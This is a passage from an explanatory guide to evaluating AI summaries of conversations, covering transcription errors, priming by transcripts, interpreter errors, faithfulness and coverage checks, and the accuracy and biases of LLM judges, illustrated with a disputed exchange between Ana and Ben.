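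Human transcribers handle silence and overlap inconsistently. In the transcripts that *For the Record* examines, a row of dots could stand for a silence, overlapping talk, a speaker breaking off, or a switch from summary to full transcription. When a suspect did not answer a question, one of the clerks Haworth interviewed would write "no audible reply", while another might write "defendant remained silent" or "defendant refuses to reply". The word "refuses" presents the silence as a decision, which can matter in court because juries in England and Wales may draw conclusions from what a suspect failed to mention.

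Leaving a pause out of a transcript can change how an answer comes across. Haworth compares part of an official transcript with the recording. An officer asks a suspect what he was going to do with a knife, and the suspect answers, "Sweet sod all actually". On the recording he waits 2.7 seconds before answering, but the transcript shows no pause. Haworth finds the transcribed answer much more confrontational than the spoken one.

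Layout can have a similar effect. In *For the Record*, a suspect says he has no memory of the act, but that if there is enough evidence he will put his hands up and say "yeah I've done it". The transcriber put those last words in a new box with a time beside them, separating them from the "if". A summariser that processed the boxes one by one could easily report them as a confession.

None of the transcripts in that study recorded emotion such as laughter or crying. The transcribers thought including it would be subjective, but leaving it out is also a choice that affects the meaning. Better notation may not be enough. A second experiment, with 250 people, confirmed the earlier finding that readers of a transcript are more inclined than listeners to disbelieve the interviewee. But both experiments used the same interview, and Tompkinson told the Public Services Committee that the direction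 of the effect will depend on the interviewee.

### Hearing what the transcript suggests

Checking a transcript by reading it while listening to the recording is risky when the audio is unclear, because the text can change what the listener hears. Fraser (2018) demonstrated this in *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*, using one minute of a covert recording from a murder trial. She asked 76 native English speakers to write down what they heard. Nearly all of them heard "money" in one part, but the rest of their versions differed wildly, and several included a barbecue. Only one person wrote "Adelaide bank account", a phrase Fraser had picked because some of the syllables in the recording vaguely resembled it.

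She then asked 37 of the participants to listen again for that phrase. Twenty-five said they definitely heard it, and the other 12 thought they did. Thirty of them made a new transcript, and 24 of these transcripts included the full phrase. The suggestion also changed what people heard in a different part of the recording, where the share who heard the word "bank" rose from 3% to 37%.

The other 39 participants listened for "At the start we made a pact", a phrase from the police transcript that had helped convict the defendant, though later research showed it was inaccurate. Nobody had heard it without prompting. Once Fraser suggested it, 11 of the 39 located it in the expected place. She attributes the difference between the groups to how well each phrase fits the sounds. This is a reason to worry about speech recognisers, because their errors may fit the sounds quite closely. Tompkinson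 gave the Public Services Committee a similar warning about AI transcripts.

The recording was extremely poor, so the effect is probably weaker on a clear phone call. But when the audio is unclear, a checker's confidence is a poor indicator of whether they have heard correctly, as Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) found in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*. Agreement between checkers who have all read the same transcript is no more reliable, since all 37 of Fraser's participants located a phrase that she had made up. Cleaning up the audio may not help either. The University of Melbourne's *Forensic audio in context* describes a documentary that claimed to have revealed four incriminating phrases by "enhancing" a recording. Listeners without a transcript heard nothing like them in either the original or the enhanced version, but some claimed to hear those exact phrases after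 reading them.

### Conversations with an interpreter

An interpreter can introduce errors into a conversation before anyone transcribes it. Rabotin and colleagues had three Spanish-speaking medical students act out five scripted medical visits as patient, clinician and interpreter. The interpreter made 20 deliberate errors by omitting, changing or adding something. In August 2025, the researchers played the recordings to AI scribes from two vendors. Vendor A's product explicitly supported Spanish, and vendor B's used GPT-4o. The recordings included the original Spanish, so a scribe could in principle have detected the errors.

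| Interpreter errors that reached the note | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Errors in the patient's speech | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Errors in the clinician's speech | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

One patient said they did not hear well and had ringing in one ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and vendor A's note added that the patient had "no other hearing problems". In another visit, the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, but vendor A recovered it from the Spanish.

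The low rates for the clinician's speech are less reassuring than they look. One clinician advised taking two tablets every six hours, and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six hours, so Rabotin and colleagues counted the error as not reaching the note. But the patient had heard "four", and a doctor reading the note would have no reason to suspect it. Another clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient had no black stools, although nobody had asked the patient about them. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as a passed-on error. If they had left out such cases, the totals would have been 9 and 11.

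The study used only 20 scripted errors, too few to show which vendor is better, and either product may have changed since. Rabotin and colleagues examined only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the speech recognition had failed on the Spanish or the scribe had transcribed it and then used the interpreter's version. An evaluator checking an interpreted conversation needs someone who understands both languages and can record what each person said and what the other heard.

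### Checking a sample against the audio

Few organisations can afford to check every recording by ear, so the evaluator has to choose a sample. The following procedure builds on the findings about police recordings:

1. Select some passages at random from each group of speakers. Add passages where an error could do particular harm, such as apologies, refusals, admissions and requests for help. Keep the two sets apart, because only the random set can provide an error rate.
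2. Give each passage to two listeners who have not seen the transcript, the summary or the case file. At least one should know the speaker's dialect. Both need good headphones and the option of writing "unclear".
3. Ask them to write down the words, the speakers, any overlaps, and any pause longer than about a second. They should describe what they hear ("quiet, crying") rather than interpret it ("reluctant").
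4. Compare the two versions and replay the passages where they differ. If the listeners still disagree, keep both versions.
5. Compare the result with the system's transcript. Sort the differences into errors of wording, speaker, order and delivery, and mark those that would change a content unit.
6. Read the summary only after finishing these steps.

If the listeners find no serious error in 60 random passages, each from a different conversation, up to about 5% of all passages could still contain one. At the 95% confidence level, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of passages checked. For clear recordings, one listener may be enough for most passages, which leaves time to check more of them.

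Someone must also be responsible for the check. Haworth told the Public Services Committee that transcribers in one police force sent their work to the interviewing officers with a note that read "Please check". The officers did not check it because the transcribers had signed for its accuracy, so possibly nobody was checking.

### Whose fault is it?

If a summary conflicts with the recording, the evaluator can correct the transcript and run the summariser again. The fault came from the transcript if it disappears and from the summariser if it remains. Because LLMs can produce a different summary each time, the evaluator should run the summariser several times on both the original and corrected transcripts and compare how often the fault appears.

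For many errors, a comparison of the recording, transcript and summary is enough:

| Ana, on the recording | Transcript | Summary | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I suppose" | "I suppose" | "Ana agreed." | Summariser |
| "I just don't sleep" | "I just sleep" | "Ana said she sleeps." | Transcript |
| "I just don't sleep" | "I just sleep" | "Ana said she doesn't sleep." | Transcript, though the summary is right |
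| "I suppose", slowly | "I suppose" | "Ana said 'I suppose'." | Transcript, if the slowness matters |
| "I suppose", slowly | "I suppose" | "Ana cheerfully said 'I suppose'." | Summariser |

In the third row, the summariser corrected an error in the transcript, perhaps by guessing from the context. The evaluator should still record the error, since a similar guess could be wrong next time.

Unclear audio needs a separate rule because there may be no correct version to compare the transcript with. If the transcript presents a guess as certain, the error is in the transcript. If the transcript marks the passage as unclear but the summary states it as fact, the error is in the summary. If both mark the passage as unclear, neither contains an error.

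Some products do not show the user the transcript, and a model that takes in audio directly may not produce one. The evaluator then has to attribute any fault in the summary to the system as a whole. Even when the evaluator can separate transcription faults from summarization faults, every fault that reaches the summary should count in the system's overall score, because the personnel officer who opens Ana's file may never see the transcript.

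## Checking whether each statement is supported

The standard procedure for finding unsupported content has four steps: split the summary into *summary statements*, which are single claims that can be checked separately; find the transcript turns relevant to each statement; judge whether the transcript supports it; and combine the verdicts into a score. A statement is supported if the transcript *entails* it, meaning that anyone who accepts the transcript has good reason to accept the statement.

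### Splitting the summary and finding the turns

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure in a benchmark called OmniCSEval. Twenty-eight models each summarised 1,800 conversations, ranging from everyday chats to medical visits and meetings. DeepSeek-V3.2 then split the 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million statements. Three other models checked whether each statement followed from its summary, and by majority vote they rejected only 0.22%. Current LLMs therefore seem to add very little that isn't in the summary when they split it.

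Splitting can still lose a disputed claim. Summary A's first sentence, "Ben apologised for calling Ana unreliable", claims both that Ben apologised and that he had called Ana unreliable. The second claim is easy to miss because the sentence only implies it. If the splitter produces only "Ben apologised to Ana", nobody will check whether he called her unreliable. Splitting too finely can add a claim that the summary didn't make. "Ana said Ben had called her unreliable" is faithful, but if the splitter turns it into "Ana said something" and "Ben had called her unreliable", the second statement is unfaithful. As with content units, a claim should stay with its speaker and its conditions.

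Ana and Ben's eight lines fit into any model's input, so the checker can read all of them. For a long meeting, the evaluator may have to search for the turns most similar to each statement, which is risky in a dispute. A search for "both agreed" will probably find "Good, so we're agreed" (line 8), but it could miss "I suppose" (line 7), which shares no words with the statement. The search should also include the turns around each match and any later turn that returns to the subject.

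A checker that reads too little of the source can fail badly. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tested four lightweight detectors of invented content, and a combination of them, on summaries of long documents. None did much better than chance. Three of the four read only part of the source, one of them just 800 characters. The errors were also small changes to otherwise faithful summaries, so they would have been hard to find even with the full source.

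### Combining the verdicts

The checker marks each statement as supported or unsupported, and may separate statements that the transcript contradicts from those it never mentions. Some schemes also allow an "ambiguous" verdict. The usual score is the share of supported statements, but this treats all statements as equally important. A summary with 19 correct statements and one false statement scores 95%, even if the false statement is "Ana withdrew her complaint". A stricter rule fails the whole summary if any statement is unsupported.

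People who label summaries do not always follow the strict rule, even when their instructions define faithfulness that way. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared ways of combining sentence verdicts and found that human labels for whole summaries are closer to an average of those verdicts. Annotators also miss small errors within sentences. In one example from TofuEval, they accepted a sentence about Resolution 20-0386 when the source referred to Resolution 21-0386. When an automatic checker disagrees with a human label, the checker may therefore be right.

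For disputed conversations, an evaluator should report the share of supported statements and list every unsupported one. The share helps compare summarisers, but a personnel officer deciding whether to trust a particular record needs the list.

### Metrics from before 2025

Researchers developed several types of automatic metric before LLMs were commonly used as judges. These metrics take little compute and are still in use, but each has a weakness that matters for summaries of conversations.

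ROUGE counts shared words or short phrases, so it can miss who did what to whom. "Ben told the whole team Ana was unreliable" shares six of its eight words with line 1. "Ana told the whole team Ben was unreliable" reverses the accusation but shares the same six words, so it gets the same score.

BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning in context. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. It can therefore match synonyms, but it also gives high scores to texts that only share a topic. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives an example in which the source sentence was about the black poplar, a rare British tree, but the summary described Northern Ireland's "first trees" appearing on a list of the year's best trees. BERTScore still gave the summary 83%. "Ana accepted the apology"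 and "Ana rejected the apology" would probably get similar scores for the same reason.

FEQA is a question-answering metric. It hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence and has a model write a question whose answer is the hidden phrase. Another model answers the question from the source, and the score depends on how well the two answers match. This can catch a wrong name or date. But for the question "Who told the whole team Ana was unreliable?", the summary gives "Ben" and line 1 gives "You", so a correct statement could fail. The summary sentence "Ana accepted" leads to the question "Who accepted?", which tests the name but not whether anyone accepted anything.

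An entailment model is trained on labelled pairs of sentences to estimate the probability that one text follows from another. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applied one to summaries of clinical trials and scored each summary by the share of its sentences with a probability above 0.5, so a sentence at 0.51 counted as much as one at 0.99. These models have improved since 2020, when Durmus and colleagues found that the one they tested mostly failed to track human judgments. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, an entailment model was the best single detector of invented content in dialogue replies. Disputes are harder to check because a speaker's claim can look like evidence that the claim is true. Given only line 1, an entailment model might well assign a high probability to the statement that Ben told the team Ana was unreliable.

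Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, tested whether combining metrics would help. People rated the faithfulness of each point in summaries of everyday chats from the SAMSum collection. The table compares the metrics' correlations with human ratings in this study and in the 2020 news study. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

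| Metric | News, close to the source's wording (2020) | News, heavily reworded (2020) | Everyday chats (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-2) | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Entailment model | 0.03 | −0.06 | Not reported |
| Question answering (FEQA) | 0.32 | 0.26 | Not reported |
| LLM judge, point by point | Not tested | Not tested | 0.58 |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the 2020 study compared summaries with their sources, while Malin and colleagues mostly compared summaries with human-written ones. Malin and colleagues also tried metrics that convert each text into a graph of who did what, but the best of these reached only 0.16.

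The researchers then trained a model on the human ratings to weight and combine all the metrics. This raised the correlation from 0.659 to 0.795 for long answers to questions, but only from 0.578 to 0.581 for dialogue summaries, a difference too small to matter. The way the LLM judge rated the summary mattered much more. Its correlation was 0.16 when it rated the whole summary at once on a five-point scale, and 0.47 when it rated each point on the same scale and the researchers averaged the results. The people had also rated point by point, which probably favoured that method.

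### How well LLM judges do on conversations

A common way to check a statement is to give an LLM judge the transcript, the statement and a definition of "supported". The judge returns a verdict, often with a reason. The organisers of a recent competition for summaries of doctor–patient conversations used Gemma 4 31B to check each claim in the entrants' notes. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports that the judge classed only 0.08% of one system's claims as hallucinated. The true rate may be higher, depending on how many errors the judge missed.

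Zhou and colleagues measured this for OmniCSEval. They had people label 2,625 statements from 120 summaries, then gave the same statements to seven LLMs. They scored each LLM by *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on supported statements and its accuracy on unsupported ones. A judge that always answers "supported" therefore gets 50%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, with 87.1%, followed by GLM-4.7 with 85.3%. GPT-4o, which many earlier studies used as a judge, scored 77.4%.

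Even a judge with 87% accuracy can raise many false alarms, because most statements in a modern summary are supported. Suppose the judge is right 87% of the time on both supported and unsupported statements, and 40 of 1,000 statements are unsupported. It will catch about 35 of the 40, but it will also flag about 125 supported statements. Only about one flag in five will be correct, so a person needs to review the flags before anyone treats them as errors.

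OmniCSEval also suggests that informal talk is harder to summarise faithfully than formal meetings. DeepSeek-V3.2, as judge, found support for 98.2% of GPT-5's statements about meetings but 93.1% of its statements about everyday conversations. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. Some of the gap could come from the judge, which may also make more errors on informal talk.

LLM judges were much less accurate in DIAL-SUMMER, a study of 192 chat summaries by Ramnath and colleagues. The researchers gave four judges definitions and examples of each error, ran each judge five times and combined the answers. The table shows balanced accuracy (%) for whole summaries.

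| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 67.2 | 68.4 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Wrong turn sequence | 78.4 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 57.4 |
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 58.7 |
| Extrinsic conversation | 62.8 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 |
| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |

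Only GPT-5 was much better than chance at detecting viewpoint distortion, the error Summary A makes with Ana's accusation. No judge did well at detecting changed meaning, such as turning "I suppose" into "agreed". Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate changes in meaning more than their annotators, who were fairly strict. That strictness may also explain part of the gap between DIAL-SUMMER and OmniCSEval. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, so current models may do better. An evaluator should test them on these two errors specifically, because a good overall score could hide a weakness in either.

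Judges do better when they can compare a flawed text with a correct version, but in ordinary use they don't have one. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes in which one note contained a single error. Eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but did little better than chance when it was an omission.

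Some organisations cannot send complaints or medical conversations to an outside company, and a smaller judge running on their own computers may be good enough. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on summaries that contained deliberate errors. Its average balanced accuracy across several languages was 78.5%, compared with 80.0% for a model eight times its size. But they tested it on news summaries and answers based on encyclopedia articles, and cite earlier evidence that LLMs agree with people particularly poorly on dialogue.

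### Lenient and strict judges

Two competent AI judges can give the same summaries very different scores. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged no hallucinations in 1,000 summaries, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged them in 25.5%. The summaries were not of conversations. Five people then reviewed a sample, and their ratings indicated that GPT-5.2 was too lenient, giving high faithfulness scores even to summaries with minor factual errors.

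A strict judge can also be wrong. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), on notes of medical visits, points out that clinicians accept paraphrase and inference that a judge with strict instructions will reject. In such cases, the clinician and the judge may be applying different standards rather than disagreeing about quality. A doctor may accept "poor sleep" where the patient said "I'm up half the night", but would object to a diagnosis that nobody mentioned.

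The judge's instructions can change the score substantially. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) developed a checklist for judging conversation summaries and revised it in rounds. One revision cut the share of consistent summaries that passed from 78.4% to 54.9%. Another tightened a question about agreement, so that a summary fails if it presents one person's conclusion as shared. The annotators had treated such summaries as inconsistent, and "both agreed" is an error of this type. But the checklist accepts a summary that gives only one of a speaker's mixed views, so a summary could pass if it reported Ana's "It's fine" and left out her lost sleep.

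Even rewording an LLM judge's instructions without changing their meaning can alter its verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models five versions of each judging prompt, which human reviewers considered largely equivalent. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Repeating an identical prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the rewordings, kappa averaged 0.69 for whether evidence supported an answer, but only 0.26 to 0.39 for qualities such as how interesting a reply was. An LLM judge's verdicts on support are therefore relatively stable. But agreement between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 was only 0.25 when they scored summaries for coherence, consistency and fluency.

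### Judges that favour their own family

An LLM judge may also prefer text from its own model or from related ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. The models came from the GPT-5.6, Claude 5, Gemini 3 and Qwen3 generations. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The answers were ranked without their authors' names, so hiding the names does not solve the problem. Revealing them reduced the effect slightly.

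Models used as judges can still favor their own outputs when they answer yes-or-no questions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained commas. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

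This preference can extend to other models in the judge's family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older open models and never let a model judge its own answers. After they controlled for quality, answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family. Familiarity may explain much of this, since the judges could predict text from their own family more easily. Swapping the order of the answers also reversed 55.4% of the verdicts. Checking statements individually avoids this order effect, because the judge doesn't choose between two texts.

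Other studies have not found family bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) detected no significant preference in any of the three families it examined, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern among its judges. The effect probably depends on the models and the task, and none of these studies measured it on summaries of conversations. Still, choosing a judge from a different family takes little effort and removes one possible reason to doubt the result.

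Judges are also often reported to prefer long answers, but this bias may matter less when they score one text at a time. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added flaws to good answers and asked judges to score them out of ten. Padding lowered the average score GPT-4o gave from 9.12 to 8.78. A factual error lowered it to 4.00, and lowered GPT-5.1's average from 9.20 to 3.38. Factual errors in answers to questions are probably easier to notice than a missing "if" in a summary.

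An evaluator should write the definition of "supported" before seeing any scores, try several wordings of it, and compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on the same type of conversation. The test set should include deliberate errors, such as a dropped condition or an accusation reported as fact. A judge that cannot find these errors is unsuitable for evaluating summaries of disputes, even if it checks names and dates accurately.

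### Two questions for disputed talk

The ordinary question, "Does the transcript support this?", is too vague when speakers disagree. Line 1 supports the statement that Ana accused Ben, but whether it supports the statement that he did what she accused him of depends on how far the checker trusts Ana. Two separate questions avoid this difficulty:

1. Did the named speaker say this, including any condition or hedge?
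2. Does the summary assert more than that the speaker said it?

The first question covers invented content, wrong speakers and lost conditions. The annotators of meetings in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) followed a similar rule: "Attribution must itself be supported, not merely the content." A summary that attributes Ben's denial to Ana fails, even though someone in the conversation said those words.

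The second question covers viewpoint distortion and conclusions that go beyond what the speakers said. A summary can assert more than they said by reporting an accusation as fact, or by describing an ambiguous reply with a verb such as "accepted" or "admitted". A "yes" to this question means the statement needs a closer look, but it doesn't automatically fail. As with the rule for attribution, the statement should fail if another speaker disputes the extra content or the reader has to decide whether it is true. It should also fail if the speaker's words leave the point open.

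"Ana said Ben had told the whole team she was unreliable" passes both questions, but "Ben had told the whole team Ana was unreliable" fails the second.

### Summary A's four statements

Summary A reads: "Ben apologised for calling Ana unreliable. Ana accepted, and both agreed the matter was closed." It contains four statements:

| Statement | Relevant lines | Lenient verdict | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
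| Ben apologised. | 4 | Pass | Fail, or pass if a conditional apology counts |
| He had called Ana unreliable. | 1–3 | Fail | Fail |
| Ana accepted. | 5 | Pass | Fail |
| Both agreed the matter was closed. | 6–8 | Pass | Fail |

Ben said "I'm sorry", so the lenient checker passes the first statement. The strict checker fails it because it leaves out his "if". An evaluator who counts a conditional apology as an apology should pass the statement and apply the same rule to every other summary in the test.

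The second statement fails either way, because it reports a disputed accusation as fact. A careless checker could pass it by accepting line 1 as true, which would give Summary A a perfect score.

For the third statement, the lenient checker treats "It's fine" as accepting the apology. That reading is reasonable, but Ana might just be trying to end an uncomfortable conversation. The strict checker fails "Ana accepted" because "accepted" rules out that possibility, but it would pass "Ana said it was fine."

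The lenient checker passes the fourth statement because it counts "I suppose" as a yes to Ben's proposal in line 6. The strict checker fails it because "I suppose" may only show reluctance to argue, and only Ben says they have agreed. The strict checker would pass "Ben said they were agreed".

The lenient checker therefore gives Summary A 75%, and the strict one gives it 0%, or 25% if the apology counts. Neither checker has misread the transcript, so a vendor that reports "75% of statements supported" also needs to publish the rule it used to decide what counts as supported, preferably with a few disputed statements and how each was judged.

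Even the strict check can pass a misleading summary. The third summary reads, "Ben said he was sorry. Ana said it was fine. Ben said they were agreed." If a conditional apology counts as saying sorry, every statement passes both questions. But the summary leaves out Ana's lost sleep and her "I suppose", and the check only tests statements that the summary contains.

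## Measuring what was left out

An omitted fact leaves no sentence in the summary to check, so the evaluator has to start with a list of content units the summary should contain and look for each one. The result depends on the list as much as on the summary.

Simply asking an LLM judge whether anything is missing works poorly. Fox and colleagues found that their judges did little better than chance at detecting omissions in clinical notes. They tried rewording the instructions, combining eight answers and letting a program rewrite the prompt, but these changes mostly affected how often a judge flagged a note, not how well it distinguished incomplete notes from complete ones. One judge flagged 42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones. Human reviewers miss omissions too. In a study Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions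 planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

Experts also disagree about which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that searches for facts missing from AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two doctors reviewed 250 facts that the tool had flagged. At least one doctor considered 141 of the omissions clinically meaningful, but both did for only 71. The count is therefore about twice as high if one doctor's opinion is enough.

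A written definition of importance can reduce disagreement about how important a detail is. When Fox and colleagues had two LLMs grade the same details for importance without a written definition, the models' agreement (kappa) was only 0.18. A different pair of models, given a written definition, reached 0.66 on a larger set.

### Calculating coverage

The simplest measure of coverage treats all units equally:

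Coverage = number of required units kept ÷ number of units required

If the units have weights, as Ana and Ben's do, the formula becomes:

Weighted coverage = total weight of the units kept ÷ total weight of the units required

In symbols, this is C = Σwᵢmᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of unit i and mᵢ is 1 if the summary keeps the unit and 0 if it doesn't.

To match units to a summary by hand, a rater can follow four steps:

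1. Read the unit and the condition for keeping it.
2. Search the whole summary for the unit, and copy out any passage that deals with it.
3. Compare the passage with the condition, and record the unit as kept, altered or missing.
4. Compare the verdicts with those of a second rater who worked independently, and settle any differences.

An altered unit counts as lost, but it is worth recording separately because it will usually fail the statement check too. Averaging faithfulness and coverage into one score would then penalise the same mistake twice.

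A model can do the matching if it gets one clear question per unit, such as "Does the summary say that Ana's lost sleep is connected with the meetings?" It should answer yes or no and quote the passage it relied on. Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge scored an incomplete note below its complete version, where 50% is chance. A judge that gave each note a single score did so 57% of the time, or 63% with a list of facts to look for. A system that gave a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list reached 79%, so the separate verdicts helped more than the list.

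Current models do this matching fairly well. For the OmniCSEval benchmark, Zhou and colleagues compared seven LLMs with people on 1,871 matching decisions. The models scored 0.93 to 0.96 out of 1 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights "kept" and "missing" verdicts equally. Hedges such as "I suppose" may be harder to match than ordinary facts, so an evaluator should first test the model on some hedges.

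### Summary A's coverage

The table scores Summary A on the list written for the personnel officer.

| Content unit | Weight | Lenient matching | Strict matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's accusation | 2 | Kept | Altered: stated as fact |
| Ben's denial | 2 | Missing | Missing |
| Conditional apology | 2 | Kept | Altered: no condition |
| Lost sleep | 3 | Missing | Missing |
| Proposal to end | 1 | Kept | Altered: does not name Ben as proposing it |
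| Hesitant reply | 2 | Missing | Altered: becomes agreement |
| **Units kept** | | **3 of 6 (0.50)** | **0 of 6** |
| **Weight kept** | **12** | **5 of 12 (0.42)** | **0 of 12** |

The lenient rater credits a unit when the summary mentions its subject, while the strict rater credits it only when the summary meets the condition in the list. Summary B gets credit for all six units even under strict matching. The third summary's three short sentences can all pass the statement check, but its weighted coverage is only 0.25, even if a lenient rater credits it with both the apology and the proposal to end.

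The choice between strict and lenient matching also affects ordinary facts. In an example from Karkehabadi and colleagues, a speaker says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well, and a summary changes this to "a large share". Karkehabadi and colleagues count the change as an omission, but a lenient rater would probably accept it. As with the statement check, the evaluator should publish the matching rule with the score.

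### What an average hides

A reader can't tell from a score of 0.42 that Summary A omits Ana's lost sleep, the unit with the highest weight. Weighting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose one summary leaves out only the lost sleep, and another leaves out the hesitant reply and the proposal to end. Both lose 3 of the 12 points and score 0.75, although the second would be more useful to the personnel officer. Without weights, the first would score higher, because it keeps five of the six units and the second keeps four.

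Omissions are even harder to detect from an average when the list is long. Fox and colleagues checked about 38 facts per note, and average coverage was 0.953 for complete notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission. Using the same verdicts, they then flagged any note that was missing a critical fact, which caught 20.6% of the incomplete notes. A cut-off on average coverage caught only 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate (2.1%). An evaluator should therefore report any missing unit of the highest weight separately, and fail the summary for it whatever its average.

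Even this rule missed most omissions. It caught none of the 57 cases where a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. That could matter to a nurse if Ana's lost sleep appeared in the case history but not in the list of actions. The false alarm rate was also higher on notes from commercial AI scribes, at 22.4% compared with 2.7% on the full test set, although some of those alarms may have been correct. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of those scribes, concludes that the threshold has to be set separately for each deployment.

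### Checking in both directions with SAUCE

Writing a list of the important facts for every conversation takes too long for large-scale testing, so some systems extract them automatically. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) describes one for informal phone calls, which often have no clear purpose to determine what a summary should contain. The system tests entailment in both directions.

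The faithfulness score is the share of facts in the summary that the conversation supports. GPT-4o extracts all the facts from the summary, and DeBERTa-v3, a smaller entailment model, compares each one with the conversation, five lines at a time. A fact counts as supported if any five-line passage scores above 0.9.

To measure coverage, SAUCE has GPT-4o extract the 20 most important facts from the conversation, because asking for every fact in a ten-minute call often produces over 100. SAUCE repeats this five times and combines the lists, so a fact that GPT-4o selects repeatedly counts more. DeBERTa-v3 then compares each fact with each line of the summary, and the coverage score is the share of the facts it finds there. SAUCE also shows which facts it matched, so that the user can check them.

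Sung and colleagues tested SAUCE on calls in Arabic, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish, many of them between friends or relatives. GPT-4o summarised English versions of the calls in 200 words. Some versions came from human transcribers and translators, and others from speech recognition and machine translation. SAUCE scored all the summaries against the human versions.

| Language | Coverage, human text | Coverage, automatic text | Faithfulness, human text | Faithfulness, automatic text |
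|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Mandarin | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Russian | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Poor transcripts and translations lowered coverage much more than faithfulness. When the text was unclear, GPT-4o tended to write general statements, which were usually true but left out the details. An evaluator who measured only faithfulness would have found few problems. But some errors changed the meaning. In one Spanish call, Carlos drives the speaker to a relative's home and receives nothing during the visit. The summary of the automatic text instead mentions a "lack of interest shown by Carlos".

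The researchers also compared summaries that four models wrote from the human translations. GPT-4o had the highest faithfulness, while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest coverage and the lowest faithfulness, so one score is not enough to choose a summariser. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, covered more than GPT-4o. In one call, a boy named Ashraf is learning baseball, karate and basketball at summer school. GPT-4o reduced this to "various sports", while Mistral listed the sports but called him Ahmad. In the same call, DeepSeek-R1 made up a reason for the approval of a green card application. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

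SAUCE's scores agreed moderately with people's rankings for coverage and weakly for faithfulness. Twelve participants ranked a small set of the summaries, which gave 132 pairs to compare. Kendall's tau was 0.475 between SAUCE's coverage score and the participants' rankings for informativeness, but only 0.259 between its faithfulness score and their rankings for accuracy. SummaC, an older entailment metric, did almost as well on accuracy, at 0.228. The participants found the task hard and agreed with one another on only 60% of pairs, so their rankings are not a firm standard.

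The entailment model is a bigger concern. Sung and colleagues tested it on an older set of statements about phone conversations. When it searched whole conversations with the 0.9 threshold, it accepted 92.2% of the supported statements but rejected only 39.7% of the unsupported ones. In one case, when a speaker said that another man "plays on MURPHY BROWN", a television series, the model accepted the statement that the speaker himself did. SAUCE's high faithfulness scores are therefore probably inflated, especially for a quarrel, where it matters who said what. Even gibberish from a damaged model scored 0.356 for faithfulness, though its coverage was zero.

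### Omissions in meetings and everyday dialogue

Another approach is to mark the lines of a conversation whose content the summary left out. In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) did this for everyday chats, emails, customer service exchanges and meetings. Their software matched a human-written and a machine-written summary to lines in the conversation. It then marked a line as omitted if the human summary used important words from it that the machine summary lacked. Annotators accepted about 95% of the sets of labels they checked.

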